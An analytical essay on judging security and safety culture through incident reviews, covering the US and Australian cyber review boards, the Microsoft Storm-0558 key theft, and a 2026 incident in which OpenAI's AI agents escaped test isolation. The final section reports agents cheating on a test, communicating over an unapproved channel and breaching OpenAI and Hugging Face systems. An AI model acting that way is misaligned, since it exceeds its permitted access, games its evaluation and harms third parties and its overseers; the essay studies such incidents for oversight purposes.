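# Auditing security and safety culture at AI developers: lessons from cyber incident reviews

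## Cyber incident review boards and the meaning of security culture

An incident review is an inquiry into why a serious event happened, such as a break-in to a company's computer systems, and what should change. A few governments have set up permanent boards to review cybersecurity incidents. They borrowed the idea from aviation, where independent investigators have studied crashes for decades. Most of the boards' findings are technical, such as a stolen key, a missing log, or a server that nobody updated. Occasionally a board also makes a claim about security culture, concluding that the technical faults share a source in the way the organization sets its priorities.

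Security culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats protection against intruders when that protection competes with other goals. Safety culture is the equivalent for preventing harm from the organization's own products or operations. A chemical plant can protect its control room from hackers and still release toxic gas into the surrounding neighborhood. For a company that builds AI models, safety culture includes preventing harm that the models cause to other people. Safety culture is the older idea, and nuclear experts brought the phrase into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

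Both definitions refer to competition with other goals, and this part matters most to an auditor. Nearly every company says that security comes first, so an auditor cannot use that statement to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Conduct is harder to fake because it requires giving something up. Suppose engineers find a serious flaw a week before a product launch. Managers can delay the launch, ship on time and record who accepted the risk, or ship on time and write nothing down. Their choice is an indicator, an observable fact that an auditor can treat as evidence about culture. One indicator proves little, since a late fix can also result from an honest mistake or a shortage of skilled people. The important charge is deprioritization, which means repeatedly giving security or safety less money, time or authority than the known risk calls for. To support it, an auditor needs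 a series of choices that consistently favor other goals.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organizations by how they handle information. In a pathological organization, people hoard information as a source of power and leaders punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, departments guard their territory and pass news along the prescribed channels, so a warning can get lost in the wrong inbox even if no one meant to suppress it. In a generative one, people send information to whoever can use it and treat a failure as a reason to inquire. These are ideal types, and a large company may contain all three. They are useful to an auditor because emails and meeting notes can show what happened to a particular warning.

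### Who reviews incidents

Organizations tend to learn little from cyber incidents on their own. In *Learning from cyber security incidents*, Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2023) screened 3,986 articles and found 30 that studied how organizations learn afterwards. Those studies described organizations that investigated causes superficially, made little effort to ensure that lessons were carried out, and did not evaluate whether the changes reduced later incidents. Thirty studies is limited evidence, but the findings help explain why governments have outsiders review incidents.

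The outsiders come in several forms, and their legal footing differs from country to country. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Body | Who sits on it | Power to obtain evidence | Freedom to name failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing board | Officials, outside experts or both, appointed ahead of any incident | From none (United States) to compulsory production of documents (Australia) | Can describe failings; the law may forbid blame |
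| Parliamentary inquiry | Elected politicians, with their staff | Often a power to summon witnesses and papers | Wide, though party interests color the result |
| Commission of inquiry | Judges or experts whom a government picks for one event | Usually a statutory power to take evidence from witnesses | Wide, within the terms of reference |
| Review commissioned by the victim | A consultancy or law firm under contract | Whatever the client grants | The client usually controls scope and publication |

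Legislatures investigate some cyber incidents. The US House Oversight Committee issued a report in 2018 on the breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In the fall of 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation into a cyberattack involving the company, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Singapore set up a commission to investigate after attackers took the records of 1.5 million patients of the health group SingHealth in 2018. Ireland's health service hired the accounting firm PwC to review the ransomware attack that crippled it in 2021, and published the review.

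The commission has the best tools for judging culture, because a priority often shows only when somebody must explain a decision under questioning. Commissioned reviewers may see more of the organization than any of the others, but they work for the party under review. Members of a standing board can compare one case with the next, and they do not have to develop procedures while evidence is being lost.

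### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the best-known standing board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. Its designers modeled it loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, housed and staffed the board. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* dates the board to September 2021, and its members first met in February 2022. Senior federal officials and private-sector executives and experts shared its 15 permanent seats.

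The board first reviewed Log4j, free software that records what a program does and that developers had built into thousands of other products. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw in it that could give attackers broad control of a machine. Somebody disclosed the flaw publicly before Log4j's volunteer maintainers had a fix ready, and defenders had to race attackers. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the board found that the organizations that coped best knew where they used the software, but that few could respond that way quickly enough. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, and it made 19 recommendations, including better software inventories and paid maintenance of critical open-source projects.

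The Log4j report shows why it is risky to infer security culture from an outcome. The maintainers had a well-established process with clear roles for vetting new code, but the dangerous feature still passed through it in 2013. There was also no single organization whose priorities the board could have judged.

That spread of responsibility also made the evidence easy to get. Reviewing its own first proceedings, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that more than 80 companies had responded, though some organizations had refused all or part of its requests. It called Log4j an "easy" case for cooperation because few of those involved faced an investigation over it, and predicted more trouble with an incident at a single organization that had reasons to keep quiet. It recommended that Congress grant a limited power of subpoena, which would allow it to legally order people to hand over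 evidence or testify. The board also complained that it had too few staff. Its charter provided for five full-time employees, and members with demanding jobs elsewhere had filled the gaps on their own time.

The second report concerned Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into major companies with simple tactics. According to Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, the report mainly recommended adopting login methods that resist phishing and improving security at phone carriers. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the board, thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice of subject because industry already knew the group well and the board had no special access. Greene argues that boards should examine specific incidents rather than issues or groups of attackers. The third report, of March 2024, examined a specific incident,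 a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, and criticized the company's security culture.

Another critic, Wheeler, argued in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* that the board had strayed from its mission of providing a definitive history of major incidents. The board never reviewed the compromise of the software company SolarWinds, even though that incident had prompted its creation.

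The industry members posed a different problem because most people who understand cloud computing well enough to judge a cloud provider work for one, have worked for one, or sell to one. Greene reports that members often recused themselves as a result. When they do, the board loses the expertise it recruited them for, but if they stay, the company under review can say that a competitor helped write the findings. Greene proposes letting the board add temporary voting members for each case. This would replace the missing expertise, though the new members would come from the same small industry.

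The board had begun its fourth review, of the Chinese group Salt Typhoon's intrusion into American telephone networks, when President Trump took office in January 2025. On his first full day, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board (Dark Reading, *Trump Fires Cyber Safety Board Investigating Salt Typhoon Hackers*, 2025). The department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources and put national security first (Security Magazine, *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, 2025). Senator Ron Wyden objected to the timing (Computing, *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*), and a group of senators including Mark Warner later asked the department to bring the board back (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). A year before the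 dismissals, Hamin, Herr and colleagues had urged Congress to write the board into law so that it could withstand "the vicissitudes of political calculus" (*Future-proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

Nothing has replaced the board. Greene noted that as of September 2025 the executive order was still in force, but the administration had appointed no new members. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describe proposals for a successor that would also cover AI. These proposals were still bills in the fall of 2026.

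### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board is based in statute, the *Cyber Security Act 2024*, which makes it harder to abolish by letter. Its seven members took office in May 2026. The chair, Narelle Devine, is the global security chief of the telephone company Telstra, and the others come from Boeing Australia, the broadband network NBN Co, the logistics firm Toll Group, an electricity distributor, a law firm and a university, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established* (2026). None of them works for a large cloud provider or an AI developer, which should mean fewer recusals but less inside knowledge in cases involving such companies.

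The minister, the national cyber security coordinator, the affected organization or a board member can refer an incident to the board. A review can start only after the immediate response has ended and the minister has approved the terms of reference, so the government can veto what the board examines. The chair first asks for information voluntarily. If an organization involved in the incident refuses, the chair can order it to produce documents, with at least 14 days to comply.

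Under the Act, the board can compel documents but cannot force an executive to sit for an interview. The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* describes this more broadly as a power to compel information. Government bodies are exempt, and the penalty for refusing is 60 penalty units, a trivial sum for a large company. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *The Cyber Incident Review Board* still invites applications to the panel of outside experts who will assist with reviews, and lists no reviews so far.

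The Cyber Solidarity Act allows the EU's existing cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to review significant attacks that cross borders. The Record reported that ENISA had not yet done so by May 2026.

### Can a no-fault board judge culture?

The Australian board conducts no-fault reviews of incidents, in which reviewers are not allowed to assign blame or legal liability. This seems to rule out discussing security culture, since telling the public that a company neglected security sounds much like blaming it.

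Under the Cyber Security Act, the board's final report must not apportion blame, provide the means to determine liability, name an individual without consent, or allow readers to think worse of an organization merely because the board reviewed it. The Act does, however, permit the board to include information from which other people may infer blame. So the board could presumably write that a company knew of a flaw for eleven months and assigned nobody to fix it, but it could not write that the company was negligent. A sentence such as "security ranked below new features" is less clear. The better reading is that the board may print it, because it explains why the incident happened without saying who should pay. No published review has tested this.

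The US board is only a partial precedent for Australia's. In 2022 it said it was "not focused on assigning blame," and two years later it criticized Microsoft's culture. But the US board was describing its own approach, while the law prohibits members of Australia's board from assigning blame.

Two other rules may limit a finding about culture more than the ban on blame does. Some of the best evidence comes from risk acceptances, which record a named person's decision to live with a known risk, but the Australian board would have to remove the name. The board must also redact material whose release would unreasonably disclose commercially sensitive information, which could well include security budgets and bonus plans. These would then go into a separate protected report for the minister and the prime minister, and the public would read a conclusion about priorities without the supporting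 figures.

A no-fault review is supposed to get franker answers in exchange for not assigning blame, but how much franker is uncertain. Greene recalls that during the Salt Typhoon response, companies worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the review board, and Greene spent weeks assuring them that the legal protections still applied. The companies were more at ease with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. People judge the risk of speaking openly by who else might hear, whatever the statute promises, so an auditor who shares an office or a reporting line with a regulator will meet the same reluctance.

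### Why look at frontier AI developers

All of these bodies start work after the damage. An audit that looks for the same signs beforehand needs a subject where neglecting security is both tempting and harmful, such as frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main asset is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training costs enormous sums, but the result is a file, and a thief who copies it can run the model and remove its safeguards. The developers also compete to release models quickly. A week spent on a security fix visibly delays a release, while nobody can see the theft it prevented.

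Outsiders see little of how the companies settle that conflict. Johnson writes that developers largely control the investigation and public reporting of their own incidents, and that they set the scope, terms and time frames for outside testers such as METR and Redwood Research. In June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. The delay is one indicator and could have an innocent explanation. Because the intruder was the developer's own product, the incident also shows why an audit of such a company has to cover safety culture as well as security culture.

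Legislators have started to respond. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signaled plans to investigate AI companies. A bipartisan bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An auditor without a legal right of entry is most like a consultant hired by a company hit by a cyber incident, who has access only on terms the company sets.

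## How one board judged Microsoft's security culture

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives a numbered list of reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also sets out the facts of the case, so readers can compare the verdict with the evidence. Some of the reasons are much stronger than others.

### The intrusion

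In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of American officials who manage relations with China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the U.S. ambassador to China. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

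Storm-0558 could get into mailboxes without anyone's password. When a person logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that works like a visitor's pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the holder in. Storm-0558 had a stolen signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens. The key was meant for personal accounts and should never have worked on a government mailbox. But a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens let the group use the key to get into practically any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

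State Department analysts noticed the intrusion first, through an alert they had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft did not discover until June 26 that the hackers were forging tokens. When the board finished its review nine months later, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

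### The decisions behind it

Microsoft designed the identity system for personal accounts more than 20 years ago, and its engineers replaced the signing keys by hand. Regular replacement, called rotation, limits the harm from a theft because a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft later automated rotation in the system for business accounts. It meant to do the same for personal accounts but had not by the time of the intrusion.

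After a major cloud outage in 2021 that it linked to manual key rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating the personal-account keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but delayed because it had difficulty hardening the system. It had no automatic alert for aging active keys. The 2016 key therefore still worked two years after its planned retirement.

The flaw in the mail service began when customers asked for a single place to look up the valid keys of both identity systems. Microsoft provided one but did not adequately update the software kits that developers used to check tokens, so some applications, including mail, accepted a key from either system.

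In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the laptop of an engineer there. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without detecting the compromise, and between April and August 2021 the group used the laptop to enter Microsoft's network and look for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other break-in by the group, but it has no direct evidence. Even if the intrusion had nothing to do with the key, it shows a weakness in how Microsoft checked the companies it bought.

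Of Microsoft's decisions, stopping key rotation most resembles deprioritization. When keeping its services running conflicted with limiting the life of its keys, Microsoft chose the services. A short pause after an outage would have been reasonable, but two years with neither manual rotation nor an automated replacement is much harder to defend. The board did not publish who made the decision, what the security staff advised, or whether anybody signed a risk acceptance. An auditor would want those records first.

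### The seven grounds

The board gave seven grounds for its verdict. The table sorts them by type and adds the main reason for caution about each.

| The board's ground | Type | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A cascade of avoidable errors allowed the intrusion to succeed | Avoidable errors | Reviewers will find errors behind almost any successful intrusion |
| Microsoft relied on a customer to notice that something was wrong | Failure to detect | The customer could see things that Microsoft could not |
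| Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked | Peer comparison | The other providers described their own controls |
| Microsoft let a compromised laptop from an acquired company onto its network | Failure to detect | Nobody has shown that the laptop led to the stolen key |
| Microsoft left an inaccurate public statement uncorrected for months | Candor | It concerns communication more than protection |
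| A different foreign group broke into Microsoft's corporate email, as the company disclosed in January 2024 | Repeat incident | The board did not investigate that break-in |
| Microsoft's products are so central that it must meet the highest standards | Standard owed | It is not evidence about what Microsoft did |

The importance of Microsoft's products determines how good its security ought to be, but it isn't evidence that the security was poor, because the products would be just as important if the security were excellent. The board needed a standard because "inadequate" means falling short of one, and a small software firm with the same record might have deserved a milder judgment. An auditor should set the standard before examining conduct and should not list it as evidence.

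The other grounds overlap. For example, Microsoft had no alarm for forged tokens. The board treated that gap as an avoidable error and raised it again when comparing Microsoft with other providers. The gap also helps explain why a customer had to alert Microsoft. An auditor who counts it three times will overestimate the evidence. The laptop, the public statement and the later break-in add more to the evidence because they involve different events and probably different teams.

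A group that the US government identifies as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service carried out the later break-in. The board relied on Microsoft's disclosures about the incident and took it as a sign that the company had still not fixed its priorities. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an incident outside the scope of the review. Well-funded intelligence services sometimes break into well-run organizations, so a reviewer has to know how the attackers got in before blaming the culture.

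Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed the significance of the company's failure to detect the stolen key when he testified to Congress in June 2024. According to the transcript, *A Cascade of Security Failures* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), he said that detection by a customer was "the way it should work," because no single organization can see everything. He added that Microsoft had itself discovered Chinese intrusions into American electricity and water companies. Smith had a point, since State Department analysts knew best which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes. But Microsoft was better placed than any customer to detect forged tokens, because only Microsoft could know that it had never issued them, and it had no alarm for such forgeries.

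### What if Microsoft had acted differently?

The Cyber Safety Review Board argued that Microsoft could have avoided the intrusion. According to the board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished automating the process and set up an alert for aging keys. The hackers could not have reached the State Department if Microsoft had not made the mistake that let personal-account keys open business accounts. If Microsoft had installed an alarm for tokens that did not match its own format, it would likely have stopped or detected the intrusion itself. It could also have blocked or detected this kind of attack if it had used other controls that its competitors had.

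The board's confidence declines along the chain, from what "would" have happened to what "could" have. The executive summary calls the intrusion preventable without distinguishing these levels of confidence.

The claim about rotation is the strongest, because a key that Microsoft had retired in 2021 would have been useless in 2023, however the thieves got it. An alert for old keys would probably have achieved less. Microsoft had stopped rotation on purpose, so at least some of its staff already knew that the keys were aging, and somebody would still have had to act on the alert. Even rotation might not have prevented the intrusion, because nobody knows how the thieves took the 2016 key, and they might have taken its replacement the same way. But if they stole the 2016 key during the 2021 break-in and then lost access, as Microsoft suspects, rotation would have stopped them.

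Investigators can also easily write a chain like this once they know which key the thieves stole. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened, makes each omission look more obvious than it was at the time. The counterfactuals show how much the missing controls mattered, but not that anyone at Microsoft ranked security below another goal, because engineers can forget to update a software kit without deciding that something else matters more.

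Auditors have nonetheless found the chain useful. Dhavase (2025), in *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, recast it as a list of controls that other organizations can check, such as scheduled rotation, alerts for aging keys, alarms for malformed tokens, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct a theft. Dhavase also points out that security programs summarize their controls at such a high level that the technical details get lost. That would explain how a company's directors could receive regular security reports and never hear about a seven-year-old signing key. These checks will find weak security, but they are a poor guide to culture because a company can install every control on the list within months of reading the board's report without changing its priorities.

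### Comparison with Google, Amazon and Oracle

Comparing Microsoft with its competitors partly answers the objection about hindsight. If other companies prepared for the same threat before 2023, Microsoft could have foreseen it too. Investigators link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, which made devices that generate login codes. Any cloud provider had more than ten years' warning that capable attackers were targeting login systems.

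According to the board, the other large American providers responded, each in its own way:

- **Google** rebuilt its identity system so that, wherever possible, it records each credential when it issues it and can later confirm that the credential is genuine. It also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the period for which other tokens remain valid.
- **Amazon** gives each user separate keys and uses them to derive a signature that authorizes only one specific action. An attacker has no general-purpose pass to steal.
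- **Oracle** requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which sign every request.

By contrast, a single Microsoft key could sign tokens for every personal account and, because of the flaw, for business accounts as well.

The evidence for this comparison is weaker than it looks. The footnotes to all three descriptions cite the board's meetings with the companies concerned, so Microsoft's competitors were describing their own security, and the board cited no independent check of what they said. It recommended that CISA validate each year which practices the large providers were using, which suggests nobody was already doing so.

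The board also compared Microsoft with a composite of major providers. It found that each practice it recommended was used by at least one major provider, but it did not find that any provider used all of them, and it criticized some for being slow to adopt newer identity standards. It compared the companies only on identity systems, where Microsoft had just failed, and Microsoft might have done better than its rivals in other areas. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the areas to compare before knowing where the organization is weak.

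Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was probably a mistake to let competitors' employees sit on the board. Representative Seth Magaziner replied that those members had recused themselves from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. The report lists 12 participating members, including a bank executive and a Verizon executive but nobody from a rival cloud provider, which is consistent with Magaziner's account. Competitors still supplied much of the evidence for the board's findings.

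The security expert Adam Shostack takes a more favorable view in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, calling the report a "well-earned rebuke" and crediting the board for talking to other leading providers. Shostack's main complaint is that dozens of footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized," including one for the number of affected organizations and one for a sentence that already names Google as the source. Shostack wants the board to justify each anonymization, as agencies do when they black out parts of public records. This matters for judging culture because a criticism from a competitor deserves less weight than the same criticism from a victim, and readers often cannot tell which they are reading.

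### The uncorrected blog post

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published a blog post about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. According to the post, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory that mistakenly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging. The hackers had compromised an engineer's account with access to that network, and Microsoft called this the most probable explanation of the theft. It also said it had finished its technical investigation.

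In fact the investigation continued, and soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realized that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. The company told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023 and said it was considering an update. Early in the review, it had told the board that the post's errors were "not material." When the board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that it could not describe its thinking about an update without disclosing information protected by attorney-client privilege. On March 5, 2024, it promised a correction in the near future. It published one on March 12, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the board's report.

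Microsoft's claim of privilege does not explain the delay. Privilege may have covered discussions between its lawyers and managers about correcting the post. But engineers had established that the snapshot was missing, and Microsoft had already told the board. The company could have corrected the post without revealing any legal advice.

Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this part of the report had surprised him most. When he asked his staff about it, they said that only a hypothesis had changed, in a way that gave customers nothing to act on. Smith said he had objected to that answer inside the company, and he conceded that Microsoft should have updated the post again. The board had already explained why customers needed the correction. A company that does not know how its signing key was stolen cannot be sure that it has closed the gap and that the thieves have no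 way back in. Customers who believed the September post would have underestimated the risk of staying with Microsoft.

The blog post depends less on hindsight than the rest of the board's evidence. Microsoft knew at the time that the statement was wrong and could easily have corrected it, but took months to do so while the board kept asking. Microsoft probably put concern about its reputation or legal exposure ahead of customers' need for accurate information, though its internal discussions remain private. In Westrum's terms, bad news reached people with the authority to act on it and stopped there. An auditor can learn much more from this episode about Microsoft's candor after an incident than about how it decided what to spend on protection.

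Smith made a similar slip at the hearing. While rejecting the idea that the hackers had been reading email for two years, he spoke of them as having acquired the key in 2021 and stored it. The board had found that Microsoft did not know when the hackers obtained it.

### From separate failings to a culture

The board conceded that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable," but wrote that together they pointed to a failure of the company's controls, governance and culture. The reasoning is that unrelated accidents should not form a pattern. If different teams repeatedly put other things ahead of security over several years, the company's priorities are a better explanation than bad luck.

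One weakness of the argument is that it starts from a successful intrusion. Large companies protect important systems with several layers of controls, and intruders succeed only when several layers fail together. Reviewers of a successful intrusion will therefore nearly always find a series of failures, even at a careful company. To show that Microsoft was worse than a careful company, the board needed to know roughly how often similar controls failed there without consequences, or what an equally thorough review would find elsewhere. Its interviews with other providers are only a partial substitute, because nobody had investigated those companies in the same depth.

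The board's verdict covers the whole company, but the end of key rotation, the unfinished automation and the missing alert all concern one old identity system. One neglected part of a very large company could have had all three failures while other departments did good work. The case against the company as a whole depends on the laptop, the blog post and the Russian break-in, each of which has the limits already described.

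The board also reported things that Microsoft did well, but it did not weigh them when it reached its verdict. Within a day of discovering the forged tokens, Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in its most senior leaders and its own board of directors. It assigned teams to investigate 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. By July 3 it had fixed the flaw in the mail service and replaced other signing keys. Shostack + Friends Blog says it was fair to include these details, but questions whether 46 parallel lines of inquiry were the most effective approach. Many people at Microsoft clearly took security seriously once they knew about an attack. The company could still have been weak at prevention, but a reviewer should be cautious about describing all of it in one word.

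Other facts in the report fit the pattern of the blog post and would have strengthened the board's case on candor, but the board left them out of its seven grounds. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA because it wanted more certainty about the cause before sharing data. It also publicly named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning the department first.

### What the claim about investment rests on

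The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management." The decision to stop rotation supports the claim about risk management, but the report offers no comparable support for the claim about investment. It gives no security budget, no count of security staff and no figures for how either had changed, and it cites no survey of employees. The board learned about Microsoft from briefings and written answers, and had no power to demand internal records. It believed that Microsoft had answered every question as well as it could, but the report does not mention any request for spending data.

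The remaining case for underinvestment is an inference from unfinished work. Microsoft had not automated rotation for personal accounts or rebuilt its aging identity system, and it lacked the logs to trace the theft. Too little money would explain all of this, but so would generous spending on the wrong projects or a well-funded migration that managers handled badly. A larger budget would help only in the first case, so an auditor who reports underinvestment on this evidence may lead the company to the wrong remedy.

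The board also did not discuss what the missing work would have cost. Shostack + Friends Blog approves of the board making recommendations without assessing their cost, as air-crash investigators also do. This makes sense for recommendations, since other agencies can estimate the cost. But a reviewer can hardly conclude that a company deprioritized security without a rough idea of both the risk and the cost.

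The board found separately that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, but it did not write that a better culture would have prevented the intrusion. Politicians soon overstated the connection between the two findings. Opening the hearing, Mark Green, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, said the report had revealed "underinvestment in essential security measures" and that the board had concluded a strong security culture would have prevented the intrusion.

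Employees can provide more direct evidence about priorities. On the morning of the hearing, the news organization ProPublica published a former employee's account of how Microsoft had rejected warnings about a different flaw. Smith said he had not yet had time to read it. One person's account needs checking, but it describes a choice and the people who made it, which the board's report almost never does.

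### The recommendations and Microsoft's reply

The board addressed four of its 25 recommendations to Microsoft in particular, though two of them also apply to other cloud providers:

1. Microsoft's chief executive and directors should focus directly on security culture, publish a plan with deadlines, and hold leaders at all levels accountable for it.
2. Its leaders should consider putting new features on hold across its cloud services and other products until security has substantially improved.
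3. Senior leaders should make security a business priority, with internal incentives to match.
4. Cloud providers should stop charging extra for detailed security logs.

The proposal to hold back features is the most revealing for an auditor, because a company cannot follow it without giving something up. But the board only asked leaders to "consider" it.

In *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. In his full testimony, he promised to carry out all 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft, including those for cloud providers in general, and 18 additional objectives of the company's own. Microsoft had grouped this work under its Secure Future Initiative, launched in November 2023, before the board reported. Smith said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it, and that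 Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and would add 800 more positions in the next. The company also tied part of its executives' bonuses to security.

Smith did not give figures for the period before the intrusion, so we can infer little about that period from these numbers. They do show that Microsoft could move a great many engineers to security work when its leaders wanted to, which makes it hard to argue that the company lacked the people to finish automating one system's keys.

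Microsoft's acceptance of the findings is weak evidence that they were right. The company sells software to the government that was criticizing it, so it had a commercial reason not to argue with the board. Smith was also less accepting under questioning than in his prepared statement. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism of the company's practices.

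In 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, wrote to all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from this ethos. Showing drift requires evidence of the culture both before and after, but for 2002 the board offered only the email. It did not examine whether employees had followed Gates's instruction.

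When Representative Rob Menendez put the point to him at the hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Smith denied that the company had drifted. He said Microsoft had hired so many security experts that other employees came to think they could leave security to them. This explanation is more flattering than the board's, since it begins with generous hiring, but it is plausible and would account for many of the same failures. An auditor could test both explanations against Microsoft's records. If the company had neglected security investment, the auditor should find rejected budget requests and security staff losing arguments over deadlines. If Smith is right, the auditor should find a large and growing security department, and product engineers who seldom raised a security problem themselves. Both explanations could also be true, in different parts of the company.

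In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security." Menendez noted that this closely resembled the instruction from 2002. Representative Laurel Lee asked Smith what the company had stopped doing. He said it had reassigned people, which had slowed or stopped other work, but he did not name a product. When Lee asked about revenue projections, Smith said he was not aware that any had changed.

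## What the review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident examined and left out

The nearest equivalent to the Microsoft case at a frontier AI developer is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's production systems, mostly while trying to cheat on the test.

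On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical account of the incident, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page study of how the agents behaved (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Both reports contain evidence about OpenAI's safety culture, mostly in passing, but neither reaches a verdict on it.

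METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intruders were their own agents only on July 20, after an internal alert. Microsoft's defense that a customer was better placed to notice an intrusion is weaker for OpenAI, because OpenAI had launched the agents and kept records of their reasoning.

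### The terms of the outside study

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside study with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal service and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack, but they exclude a warning sign that OpenAI's staff saw in late May and the week after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later, so the first eleven days of the period also got little attention.

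The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last omission mattered because reports of other incidents involving OpenAI's agents soon followed, including the breach at Services Australia.

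OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the study except a general description of its scope and terms. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of those redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, information that might have helped explain why the company was running it.

METR also disclosed that it relies on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It wrote that this worry had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but the study's appreciative tone toward OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI behaved well.

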